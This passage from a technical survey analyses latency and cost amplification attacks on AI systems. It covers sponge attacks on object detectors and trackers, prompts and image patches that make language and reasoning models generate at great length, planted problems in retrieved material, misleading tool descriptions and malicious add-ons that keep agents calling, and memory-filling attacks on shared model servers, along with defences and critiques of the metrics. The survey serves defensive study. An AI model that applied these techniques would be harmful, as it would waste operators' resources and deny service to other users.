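| | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 2.19 | 78% |

None of these combinations missed a deadline under the standard attack. In the stress test, RT-DETR with ByteTrack missed a quarter of its deadlines at a factor of 1.90, while YOLO26 with the same tracker missed none at 3.10. RT-DETR is the slower detector, so it had much less time to spare.

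A stage whose running time doesn't depend on the number of detections can also make an overload look less severe. BoT-SORT normally corrects for the camera's own movement before it matches boxes to tracks, which takes 12 to 21 milliseconds whatever the detector reports. A flood of false objects made the tracker 3.08 times slower with that step off and 1.23 times slower with it on. Total latency was higher with the step on, so a team that compared only the ratios might pick the slower system as the safer one.

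Limiting the number of boxes that reach the tracker reduced the slowdown but also discarded ordinary detections. For RT-DETR under the standard attack, a limit of ten boxes per frame lowered the slowdown factor from 1.08 to 1.01 but let through only 42% of the boxes from unattacked frames. Avoiding such a small delay does not justify losing that many detections. The limit would be more useful against an attack that produced many more boxes, which the test did not include.

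The result applies to an attacker who knows the detector and can alter the digital picture between the camera and the network. Many of the false objects were things like chairs and umbrellas, so a driving system that discards these before tracking would avoid some of the extra work. The tests also ran the detector and tracker one after the other. If they run at the same time on successive frames, a slower tracker doesn't reduce the frame rate until it becomes the slowest stage. After that, the frame rate can fall almost as sharply as the tracker alone slows down.

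### Are these attacks practical?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, conclude that attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS) in their current form "are just fantasy". They built a test framework called EVADE and applied it to four attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. The tests covered 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms and 3 image datasets.

An attack made for one YOLO version or size didn't work on another, so the attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim runs. Fixed patterns like those in Phantom Sponges stopped working on a different image dataset, even when both datasets showed traffic. The attacks still worked after the same model was converted to another file format.

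Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the times with latency budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no model could pass on enough candidates to exceed these budgets. YOLOv5 passes on at most about 25,000 candidates and the newer YOLOv8 about 8,000, so YOLOv8 produces roughly a tenth as many possible pairs. On an ordinary processor, attacks could make NMS take up to two seconds with YOLOv5 but less than 500 milliseconds with YOLOv8.

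They also tried three defences. On a small YOLOv8 model, the attacks left between 152 and 300 boxes after NMS, compared with about 5 for ordinary pictures. A program that cleans up altered images brought the count back to 5 for all four attacks. JPEG compression did nearly as well, although 55 boxes remained under Overload. It was also less consistent on other models. The third defence lowered the maximum number of reported objects from 300 to 10, and 6 to 8 boxes remained. None of these tests used an adaptive attack.

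Gu and colleagues object to the per-attack results because Monteuuis and colleagues counted the boxes that came out of NMS, while the time NMS takes depends on how many go in. In the YOLO software that Monteuuis and colleagues used, the maximum is an emission cap, applied after NMS has made its comparisons. Lowering it to 10 guarantees a count of 10 or less even if NMS makes as many comparisons as before. The objection is right about the third defence but weaker against the other two, which change the picture before it reaches the detector and so probably reduce the candidates as well. It doesn't apply to the transfer problem or the timings on artificial boxes, though the survey notes that those timings were calculated from NMS speed, not measured for each attack on each platform.

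There is still a conflict with *Overload*, where attacked pictures took well over 100 milliseconds on a device with a graphics processor. Differences in software may explain the conflict. *Can't Slow Me Down* attributes part of the NMS delay to moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor, and a test that runs NMS entirely on the graphics processor would leave out that part. The time budget also matters, because a delay that fits within 100 milliseconds can still miss a 33-millisecond deadline.

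EVADE did not cover attacks delivered with a projector. According to the survey, researchers who projected patterns onto real surfaces reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds, but their code was not public, so Monteuuis and colleagues could not test the attack. They expect, but have not shown, that it has the same weaknesses as Phantom Sponges.

The evidence against NMS attacks is fairly strong for a recent YOLO model that runs NMS on a graphics processor, especially if the attacker doesn't know the exact model. It is weaker for older models and for NMS on an ordinary processor. It has little bearing on trackers, because all four attacks in EVADE targeted NMS. Capping reported objects at 300 limits how many reach the tracker in each frame, but the developers of TrackShield, a tracker defence, found that SlowTrack still worked against ByteTrack under a cap of 500. To check both stages without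 building an attack, an operator can time NMS with as many candidates as the model can produce and the tracker with as many tracks as its settings allow.

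## Language models that write or reason for too long

An object detector's design limits how many boxes it can propose. The only comparable limit on a language model's output is the maximum length its operator sets, which is usually far longer than an ordinary answer.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model takes longer to write a token than to read one, because it reads a prompt's tokens together but needs a full pass for each token it writes. Reading a long prompt still takes a lot of computation, because the model relates the prompt's tokens to one another, and this part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. But an operator can count a prompt's tokens and refuse it before the model reads it, whereas output tokens can't be counted until the model has written them.

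Every new token also refers back to all the text before it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, include this in their formula for the cost of writing. For a prompt of *P* tokens and an output of *N* tokens, the number of references back is roughly:

references back = *P* × *N* + *N*² ÷ 2

After a 100-token prompt, an output of 1,000 tokens needs 600,000 of these references, and an output of 10,000 tokens needs 51 million, or 85 times as many. The total work grows more slowly because each pass also includes a large amount of work, such as moving the model's weights, that doesn't depend on the text's length. The number of output tokens is therefore a fair measure of the total work for a single request of this size.

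### Why the input affects the stopping point

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, including the end-of-sequence token, which ends the output. The prompt influences all these probabilities, including the probability of stopping.

A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose the model has the same chance *h* of stopping at every step, and the operator cuts off the output at *B* tokens. Then:

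average output length = (1 − (1 − *h*)ᴮ) ÷ *h*

*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to analyze output length. The table gives rounded results for two limits.

| Chance of stopping at each step | Average length, limit of 1,024 | Average length, limit of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1,000 | 11,200 |
| Never | 1,024 | 16,384 |

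The limit makes no difference to a model that normally stops after about 200 tokens, so an operator who watches only ordinary traffic has no reason to lower it. Once an input makes stopping rare, the limit determines most of the cost. It also gives an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve:

maximum amplification factor in output tokens = output limit ÷ ordinary output length

### Translation models in 2022

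*NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this weakness in machine translation. In one example, adding one letter to a German word raised the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. The researchers attacked three public translation models, with full access to each model's internals. The next table shows the amplification factor for translation time on an ordinary processor after one change to a sentence.

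| Model | Output limit | One letter added | One token replaced | One word replaced, sentence structure kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 8.6 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Google T5 | 200 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

Chen and colleagues summarise these results as a latency increase of 85% to 3,153%. That range excludes two smaller increases for the AllenAI model, 27% from adding one letter and 49% from replacing one token.

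The model with the highest limit had the largest factor. The limit also seems to have restricted T5's outputs. Changing two tokens instead of one lengthened them slightly, but changing a third had no effect, as one would expect if they had already reached the 200-token limit. However, the comparison isn't a controlled test of the limit, because the models differ in other ways. AllenAI's model had the same limit as T5 but slowed down much less.

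Chen and colleagues examined 1,455 public translation models and found that 1,370 had high output limits, between 500 and 600 tokens. None of the configuration files they could collect set a time limit, which they say is because a suitable limit depends on the hardware.

They argue that lowering the limit is impractical because translations vary so much in length. In a collection of United Nations documents, a limit of 42 tokens would have cut off about half of the translations from Chinese into Russian. But the same data support a smaller reduction. Among about 52 million sentence pairs in five language combinations, the longest translation had a length of 180. A limit of 200 would have cut off none of them, and the maximum amplification would have been less than half of what a limit of 512 allows. Longer passages would need a higher limit, or software that splits them into sentences first.

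### Prompts that keep a model writing

Engorgio, which Dong, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is a white-box attack on text models that makes the end-of-sequence token less likely. It has done poorly in later comparisons on reasoning models. Miao and colleagues tested it on school mathematics questions with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and it multiplied the output length of three open models by 1.3, 1.5 and 3.4. Liu and colleagues sent Engorgio prompts to ten models without using those models' internals, and the average output was shorter than for simple factual questions. Both teams were promoting attacks of their own, and the second test denied Engorgio the access it needs. The results are therefore better evidence that its prompts transfer poorly to other models than that it is weak against the model they were made for.

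Chatter Attack, from November 2026, puts a short string of mostly meaningless text in front of an ordinary question. The model then keeps returning to its earlier reasoning instead of settling on an answer. Miao and colleagues tested white-box and black-box versions on the same three models with the same limit. The table gives their results for the school mathematics questions.

| Model | Ordinary output, tokens | White-box attack, tokens | White-box factor in tokens | White-box factor in time | Black-box factor in tokens |
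|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 22 | 18.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 3,298 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The headline figure, a factor of 31.5 increase in answer length, comes from the smallest of the three models on the easiest of the three mathematics sets. Its ordinary answers there were 424 tokens long, so the token limit allowed a factor of at most 39, and the attack came close to that. On a harder set, the same model normally wrote 1,271 tokens and the factor fell to 7.5. QwQ's factor was below 2 on two of the three sets.

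The attack also makes the answers less accurate. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 99% to 70% on the school questions and from 93% to 16% on the harder set. Miao and colleagues explain that many outputs reached the limit before the model had given a final answer. An operator could notice this by counting how many requests end at the limit.

The attack was less effective when the model chose its words more randomly. Operators can adjust this randomness, which determines how often the model picks a less probable token. The smallest model's attacked outputs fell from an average of 14,984 tokens at the least random setting tested to 8,356 at the most random, apparently because an unusual token sometimes broke the pattern. Miao and colleagues add that the attack is less effective on conversational models that do not write out their reasoning.

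Text prepared on the open models had only a modest effect on commercial services. It lengthened the output of OpenAI's o3 by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7, and that of DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 on two of the question sets. The black-box version had a larger effect on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It increased the output on school mathematics by a factor of 12, from 240 tokens to 2,860, and on three demanding sets of tasks by factors of 2.6 to 3.2. Miao and colleagues don't report the output limits for these services. Their black-box method also relies on the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, so a service that returns only text would be harder to attack this way.

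### Pictures that lead to long descriptions

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text. In these systems, one network turns the picture into a form that the language model can process alongside the prompt. Altering the picture can therefore make the model write a longer answer even if the prompt stays the same.

Verbose Images, which Gao, Bai and colleagues published in 2024, does this with full access to the model. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on four open models. It lengthened descriptions of everyday photographs by 4% on the oldest model and by 58 to 84% on the other three. The output limit was 512 tokens for the oldest model and 1,024 for the rest. They confined every attack to 5% of the picture, a restriction built into ChronoPatch, so the results may understate what Verbose Images can do when it can alter the whole image.

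ChronoPatch, from November 2026, needs much less access. The attacker sees only finished answers and looks for small patches in the picture that make the answers longer. The table shows the results on Flickr30K, a set of photographs.

| Model | Output limit | Ordinary output, tokens | Attacked output, tokens | Factor in tokens | Factor in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 512 | 23 | 32 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
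| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 1,024 | 126 | 183 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,024 | 407 | 921 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1,024 | 243 | 1,015 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

An attack can lengthen a model's output by at most the ratio of the output limit to the ordinary length. Nearly all of InternVL3's outputs reached the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a larger factor. BLIP's limit would have allowed a factor of over 20, but the attack achieved only 1.4.

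The extra text was often repetitive. In InternVL3's descriptions of another set of photographs, the share of repeated four-part sequences rose from 8% to 66%. In these tests, the models always chose the most probable next token and had no safeguard against repetition. A service that uses some randomness or penalises repetition may be less vulnerable.

Xing and colleagues also tested three commercial services, using no more than 500 requests for each.

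| Service | Factor in output tokens | Factor in time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Xing and colleagues don't give the output limits, and these increases are too small to suggest that the answers reached them. In every case, response time rose proportionally more than output length. Claude's answers had 38% more tokens but took more than twice as long. The times were measured at the customer's end, so they include network delays and queues. Ordinary and altered pictures were sent in random order to reduce the influence of changing load, but the number of output tokens is still better evidence of extra computation.

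Finding a suitable picture takes many requests. On open models of the Qwen3-VL family, 500 requests were enough to reach the output limit for 92% of pictures with the smallest version but only 36% with the largest. An attacker who sends hundreds of requests to double the work caused by one more gains little unless the finished picture can be reused many times. Xing and colleagues expect the picture to keep working while the model and its settings stay the same.

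### The wider range of reasoning models

A reasoning model may need thousands of tokens to answer a short question, which a model that answers directly usually doesn't, because working through a hard problem can take many steps, false starts and checks. Its operator therefore has to set a high limit on output length, and an attacker can exploit that limit with a question that only looks as though it needs long reasoning.

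Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at great length. The puzzles read like normal requests, so filters rarely flagged them. The training used the internals of an open model, but attacking each target needed only ordinary queries. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on ten models, including three commercial ones. The table compares the average output length, including reasoning and answer, of some of these models on simple factual questions, problems from a mathematics competition, and the most effective version of the puzzles.

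| Model | Factual questions | Competition mathematics | ReasoningBomb puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no separate reasoning) | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| Kimi-K2 (no separate reasoning) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

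The two DeepSeek models show how reasoning widens the range of output lengths. V3's outputs were about 4,000 tokens longer for hostile puzzles than for factual questions, while those of R1, the reasoning model, were more than 20,000 tokens longer. The ratios between the two lengths are much closer, at 21 and 27, because R1 also writes more in reply to an easy question. Kimi-K2 has a higher ratio, 56, but its replies to the hostile puzzles are the shortest in the table.

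Liu and colleagues report that the puzzles produce six to seven times as much output overall as ordinary queries. Their baseline averages the factual questions with a set of trick questions that have longer answers. The puzzles produce 16 times as much output as the factual questions alone, but only 1.6 times as much as competition mathematics. They would therefore be a severe attack on a service that answers quick factual questions, but only somewhat heavier than the usual work of a service for mathematicians.

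The output limit was probably around 32,000 tokens. One version of the attack made Nemotron-3 produce 32,530 tokens on average, with very little variation, which Liu and colleagues describe as near the limit. Most of the other averages are well below that, so the limit did not determine every result.

### Why a ratio of 286.7 is not an amplification factor

Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" (output tokens divided by prompt tokens) of 286.7 for another version of the attack, which used prompts of about 60 tokens and produced outputs of about 17,100. The version that produced 18,759 tokens used longer prompts and had a ratio of 103.7.

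An amplification factor compares a hostile input with an ordinary one. This ratio compares the length of an output with the length of its own prompt, so ordinary requests can score highly too. The competition mathematics problems, which nobody wrote as an attack, had a ratio of 96.6. The puzzles had a ratio three times as high but led to only 1.4 times as many output tokens. The rest of the difference comes from the puzzles' shorter prompts.

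The ratio can also understate an attack's effect. AutoDoS, an earlier attack in the same comparison, used prompts of about 5,200 tokens and produced outputs of about 11,600. Its ratio was only 2.2, although its outputs were ten times as long as those for factual questions. The ratio is useful when a service limits prompt length, because it measures how much output an attacker can cause with a short message, but it doesn't measure how much more computation a request takes than normal.

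### Reasoning about planted material

Many applications search documents or websites and add what they find to the user's prompt. OverThink, an attack by Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), plants a distracting problem in such material. The model works on the planted problem as well as the user's question, and can still answer the user correctly. Kumar and colleagues reported reasoning up to 46 times as long as normal. The user who sends the request is innocent, so blocking their account would punish a victim. An application owner who pays by the token also pays for the extra reasoning.

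Later tests suggest the effect varies greatly between models. Miao and colleagues ran four versions of OverThink as a black-box attack on their three open reasoning models, again with a limit of 16,384 tokens. On school mathematics, output ranged from 0.8 to 3.4 times its usual length, so some versions made a model write less. Accuracy stayed above 90% in all twelve combinations of version and model. On the harder problems, however, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 93% to between 64% and 86%.

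In tests by Liu and colleagues, one version of OverThink made DeepSeek-V3 generate only 100 tokens, but it made the reasoning model MiniMax-M2 generate 31,498. It made GPT-5 generate 11,301, more than any version of their own attack did. A poor average is therefore not a reason for an operator to dismiss OverThink, and results from one model may not apply to another.

### Changing only the limit

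Liu and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the translation study lacked. They simulated a server that handles one request at a time. Puzzles from their attack made up 10% of the requests, and the rest were simple factual questions. They then repeated the simulation with four different output limits.

The share of computing time taken by the hostile requests also reveals how long each one took compared with an ordinary request. If a tenth of the requests take a share *s* of the time, then:

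amplification factor in time = (*s* ÷ 0.1) ÷ ((1 − *s*) ÷ 0.9) = 9*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Output limit, tokens | Computing time taken by hostile requests | Amplification factor in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 3.4 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 6.8 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 12.0 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 16.2 |

Doubling the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens doubled the amplification factor, which suggests that nearly all the hostile outputs reached the limit. The last doubling raised the factor by only about a third, because more of the outputs ended before reaching the limit. With the same puzzles, the operator's choice of limit changed the strength of the attack almost fivefold. Lower limits also cut off legitimate long answers. The simulation could not show this drawback because its simple questions were too short.

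A token limit enforced by the software around a model stops its output even when poisoned training data or altered weights keep the model from ending it. Gu and colleagues include both among the ways to exploit a model's stopping behaviour.

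## Agents, model pipelines and shared servers

A limit on output length applies to one answer, but many applications run a language model several times to complete one task. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a file reader, reads the result and decides what to do next. The computation adds up over all the steps. In other systems, one model's output determines how often other models run. When customers share a server, one customer's requests can slow down everyone else's.

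### Why a limit on each reply does not limit the task

The software around an agent usually sends the model the task's history at every step, so the model reads the early text many times. In the coding agents studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), each round included all the earlier prompts and replies.

Here is an invented example. An agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions. In each call it writes 200 tokens and gets back a result of 800 tokens, so the history grows by 1,000 tokens per call. After *n* calls:

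tokens read = 2,000 × *n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

| Call | Tokens read in this call | Tokens read so far | Tokens written so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 | 4,000 |

In this example, the agent reads 65,000 tokens in ten calls, but a limit of 500 tokens per reply would never take effect. With twenty calls, it would read 3.5 times as many tokens. Similarly, *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents' token use, notes that the tokens needed to finish a task depend on both the number of remaining calls and the length of their inputs.

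Providers often charge less for text the server has kept from the previous call. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten agents' histories, counts cached text at a tenth of the normal rate. In the invented example, only 11,000 of the 65,000 tokens are new, so the input would cost as much as 16,400 new tokens. Shortening the history whenever it passes a threshold also makes each call cheaper. But as *Beyond Token Savings* points out, the threshold does not limit the total cost, because the agent can always make another call.

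### Tools that keep an agent calling

Users often connect agents to tools that other people wrote. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's description and messages, so whoever controls that text can influence how often the agent calls the tool. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested this using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. They changed only the text, and the misleading version led the agent to make a long chain of calls, writing a lot in each, before the tool returned its normal result.

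The tests covered six models and 464 queries from two public collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Each query needed one tool. The agent ran in a simulator that returned placeholder results, and no single reply could exceed 16,384 tokens. The table shows the averages for BFCL. The last column counts a query only if the agent both entered the long chain and completed the task.

| Model | Ordinary output, tokens | Attacked output, tokens | Factor in output tokens | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, long chain |
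|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 84% | 78% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100% | 94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 89% | 83% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 99% | 83% |

All the attacked outputs were more than three times the length limit for a single reply. The agents still completed most of their tasks, so a user who looked only at the final answer would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

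The factor of 658 counts only output tokens, not money or the history the agent rereads, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as an increase in cost per query. It comes from the model with the shortest attacked output in the table, and it is large because that model's ordinary answers were very short. The smallest factor in the study was 66, for Seed-32B on ToolBench. Measured energy use rose by factors of about 100 to 560. *OTora*, a framework for testing agents, covers a similar threat, in which an attacker makes an agent reason longer or use more tools without spoiling the result.

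### Smaller increases in a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of attack outside a simulator. They installed a malicious add-on in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and connected the assistant to three models through the interfaces that paying customers use. The table gives the median results for the most demanding version of the attack.

| Model | Ordinary input, tokens | Attacked input, tokens | Factor in input tokens | Attacked output, tokens | Cost at full list prices |
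|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | 1,273 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | 5,333 | $0.19 → $1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 |

These factors are far below 658, partly because even a simple request already used thousands of input tokens. OpenClaw sends its own instructions and a description of every installed add-on with each call. Gemini and DeepSeek also kept their outputs short by writing short scripts to produce the text that the add-on required. Most of the remaining increase came from rereading the history. Claude did not return the expected result in this version, although it did in two milder ones.

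More than 90% of the attacked input was cached text. If that text were billed at a tenth of the normal rate, the attack would still multiply the input cost by about 16 for Gemini, but the factor would fall to 3.1 for Claude and 2.3 for DeepSeek. Dong and colleagues compared the attack with normal use of the agent, so their factors do not isolate the add-on's effect on the same task. The factors are still a better guide than the simulator to what a user of such an agent might pay.

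### When the input decides which models run

Many systems pass data through a chain of specialised models, called a pipeline. In a traffic-monitoring pipeline, for example, a detector might send each person it finds to a face-recognition model and each car to a number-plate reader. The work for one picture is then:

total work = sum over all models of (number of runs × work per run)

In an example from *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), each car that a detector reports is sent for number-plate reading, which takes about 332 billion operations, and each person is sent for face recognition, which takes about 10 billion. A false car therefore causes roughly 32 times as much further computation as a false person. Attacks on the detector alone do not exploit this difference. AESOP alters the picture so that the detector reports many objects of the kind that leads to the most computation.

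The next table shows the white-box results for five pipelines. The last column gives the best result from Overload, Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack, three attacks aimed only at the detector.

| Pipeline | Ordinary time | Attacked time | Factor in time | Factor in operations | Best detector-only attack, factor in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 0.045 s | 13.7 s | 303 | 329 | 103 |
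| Wildlife monitoring | 0.021 s | 8.8 s | 419 | 2,028 | 22 |
| Smart-home alerts | 5.7 s | 11.7 s | 2.0 | 870 | 7.5 |
| Expressway surveillance | 0.022 s | 5.8 s | 263 | 2,408 | 117 |
| Missing-child alerts | 5.0 s | 24.7 s | 4.9 | 622 | 112 |

The advantage was largest where only one kind of object triggered heavy computation. In the wildlife pipeline, the detector passed only elephants to a detailed classifier and discarded everything else. Phantom Sponges filled the detector's output with false objects, but total operations fell slightly, to 0.96 times normal.

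The smart-home and missing-child pipelines end with a large language model, which accounts for most of their ordinary running time. Li and colleagues conclude that an attack could increase the amount of computation by a factor of hundreds while adding only seconds of delay. This conclusion is not supported by their operation counts, which seem to leave out the language model. A model with 70 billion weights, the size they used, needs about 140 billion operations per token, but they list only 3 billion for an entire ordinary smart-home request.

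Attackers with less access did less damage. When they knew the pipeline's structure but had to prepare the pictures on a different detector, the increase in operations fell to a factor of between 3.6 and 58. Most of the models in the five pipelines were untrained, so the results are better evidence of how computation adds up than of how deployed detectors would behave.

### Lost throughput or lost data

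To address that weakness, Li and colleagues rebuilt the traffic pipeline with trained models. They then tested three common ways of handling load: raising the confidence threshold to discard doubtful detections, processing several objects together in batches, and using a bounded buffer that discards new objects when the queue is full. In this test, every picture in the attack rows was an attack input.

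| Pictures and settings | Pictures per second | Plate readings made | Plate readings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, higher threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batching and buffer | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |
| Ordinary, buffer only | 0.550 | 6 | 0 |

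The threshold removed 40% of the requests for plate readings, but the remaining false cars still kept throughput very low. The buffer restored 50 to 69% of normal throughput by discarding 96.1 to 96.7% of the requests. An operator who watched only pictures per second would have seen a partial recovery and missed that the system was discarding nearly all its detections.

Li and colleagues infer that a system in this state would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles, but the test did not measure that. Nearly all the discarded requests must have been for false cars, since ordinary pictures produced only six requests in total. A buffer that treats requests for real and false cars alike would probably discard many real ones too, but the share would depend on their place in the queue.

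The defences worked better when hostile pictures were rare. When one picture in a hundred was hostile, throughput without a defence fell from 0.66 to 0.32 pictures per second, and the threshold and batching together raised it to 0.69. When one in ten was hostile, throughput fell to 0.04, and the same two defences raised it only to 0.11.

### How requests share a server

A language-model server can produce the next token for many requests in one step. Older systems grouped requests into fixed batches, so new requests had to wait until the longest answer in the batch was finished. Modern servers use continuous batching, which gives a waiting request a place in the batch as soon as any answer ends, so a long answer occupies one place but does not hold up the rest.

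Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, calculate that the length of a hostile request's output does not affect how long other users wait, provided that the server has enough free memory and is not overloaded. Under these conditions, on a server with 16 places, where reading the hostile prompt takes 100 milliseconds, one hostile request adds about 6 milliseconds to another user's wait.

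Memory is harder to share than places in a batch. Each request's key-value cache, which stores results for its earlier tokens, grows with every token and normally stays in the graphics processor's memory until the answer is complete. For example, if the memory has room for 100,000 tokens and an ordinary request needs 1,000, the server can handle 100 ordinary requests at once. Ten long requests holding 9,500 tokens each would leave room for only five ordinary ones.

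vLLM, a widely used serving program, admits requests in order of arrival by default. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, all those behind it wait as well, even the ones that would fit. Running requests can also outgrow the memory. vLLM then interrupts the newest one, discards its cache and puts it back at the front of the queue. When that request resumes, the server has to process its prompt and everything it had written so far again. A few more tokens from one customer can thus force the server to reprocess thousands of another's.

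An attacker can also overload a safety filter that reasons about each request. Gu and colleagues count such filters among the shared resources whose overload burdens other users.

### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues built Fill and Squeeze, an attack that fills the shared memory and then keeps it nearly full. The attacker needs only an ordinary customer's access. In the paper's first version, they report that other users waited 20 to 280 times longer for the first token of their answers than under earlier attacks. The revised version also gives waiting times without an attack. The next table shows the average wait on a vLLM server with one graphics processor. ExtendAttack, like Engorgio, tries to lengthen a model's output.

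| Model | No attack | Engorgio | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.12 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 0.10 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s |

Fill and Squeeze made the wait about 70 to 740 times as long as normal. On the Qwen model it needed 180 requests, while Engorgio sent 4,613 and had no effect on the wait. Engorgio never filled the memory far enough for the server to interrupt a request. ExtendAttack did, and it delayed other users on all three models. Long outputs therefore caused delays mainly when they strained the shared memory. They can strain it without a special strategy, since ExtendAttack caused a longer delay than Fill and Squeeze on the DeepSeek model.

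The averages don't show how the waiting was distributed across users. On the Qwen model, p99 latency to the first token was 400 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests account for at least 4 seconds of the 11-second average. On Gemma, p99 was 168 seconds and the average was 98, which suggests that most users waited a long time.

An attack can slow other users' answers without lengthening the wait for the first token. Engorgio left that wait unchanged on the Qwen model but raised the time for each later token from 35 to 48 milliseconds. Zhou and colleagues also ran an ordinary workload beside their agents, and it produced 35 to 66% fewer tokens per second during the attack, although the agents' requests never pushed memory use above about 74%. The server has to read more data at each step when more text is cached, so everyone's answers can slow down well before the memory is full.

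More memory and shorter texts both weakened Fill and Squeeze. At a fixed strength, the attack no longer worked when the model ran across eight graphics processors. It also failed to delay the first token on a Llama 3.1 model limited to 8,192 tokens of context. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the context limit and the model's tendency to stop early.

SGLang, another serving program, was vulnerable to simpler attacks. On Gemma, an earlier long-output attack made users wait 267 seconds on average, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. When SGLang admits a request, it reserves room for up to 4,096 tokens of future output, so requests that allow long answers can use up its token budget before the memory is full. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests without limiting how much of the shared memory one customer could hold. They expect a strict enough limit to prevent a single customer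 from filling it.

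## Measuring exposure and judging when extra cost becomes failure

Operators have to measure their own systems, because an amplification factor measured on one system is a poor guide to another. The same attack can be harmless to one service and stop another, depending on the hardware, the settings and how much delay each system can tolerate.

### A measurement procedure

The team first lists every stage where the amount of work depends on what an input contains. For each stage, it picks a count that determines how much work the stage does.

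| Stage | What to count |
|---|---|
| Hash table | Comparisons between keys |
| Regular-expression matcher | Matching steps |
| Early-exit network | Layers run |
| Non-maximum suppression | Candidate boxes that enter the stage |
| Object tracker | Tracks multiplied by boxes |
| Language model | Tokens read and tokens written |
| Agent | Model calls and total tokens |

The team then runs ordinary traffic through the system and records the count and the elapsed time at each stage. It needs the full distribution of results because even ordinary inputs can differ a lot. *DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured five combinations of image datasets and classifiers that skip layers or stop early. With one classifier, RaNet, the slowest ordinary image took 14 times as long as the average on a CPU, although no image needed more than 4.5 times the average number of operations.

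Elapsed time matters to users, but it also changes with the processor's temperature and with whatever else is running. Counts of a program's steps are much steadier. Petsios compared the two measures in a search for lists that slow down OpenBSD's quicksort. The search found a list that took 3.3 times as many instructions as the easiest one when it was guided by step counts. When it used measured time instead, timing noise made it keep many of the wrong lists, and it never got past a 23% slowdown.

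A count alone can also mislead. The next table shows the average increases that DeepPerform's altered pictures caused on a small Nvidia computer, under one of the two limits on how much a picture could change.

| Network and pictures | Extra operations | Extra time, ordinary processor | Extra time, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
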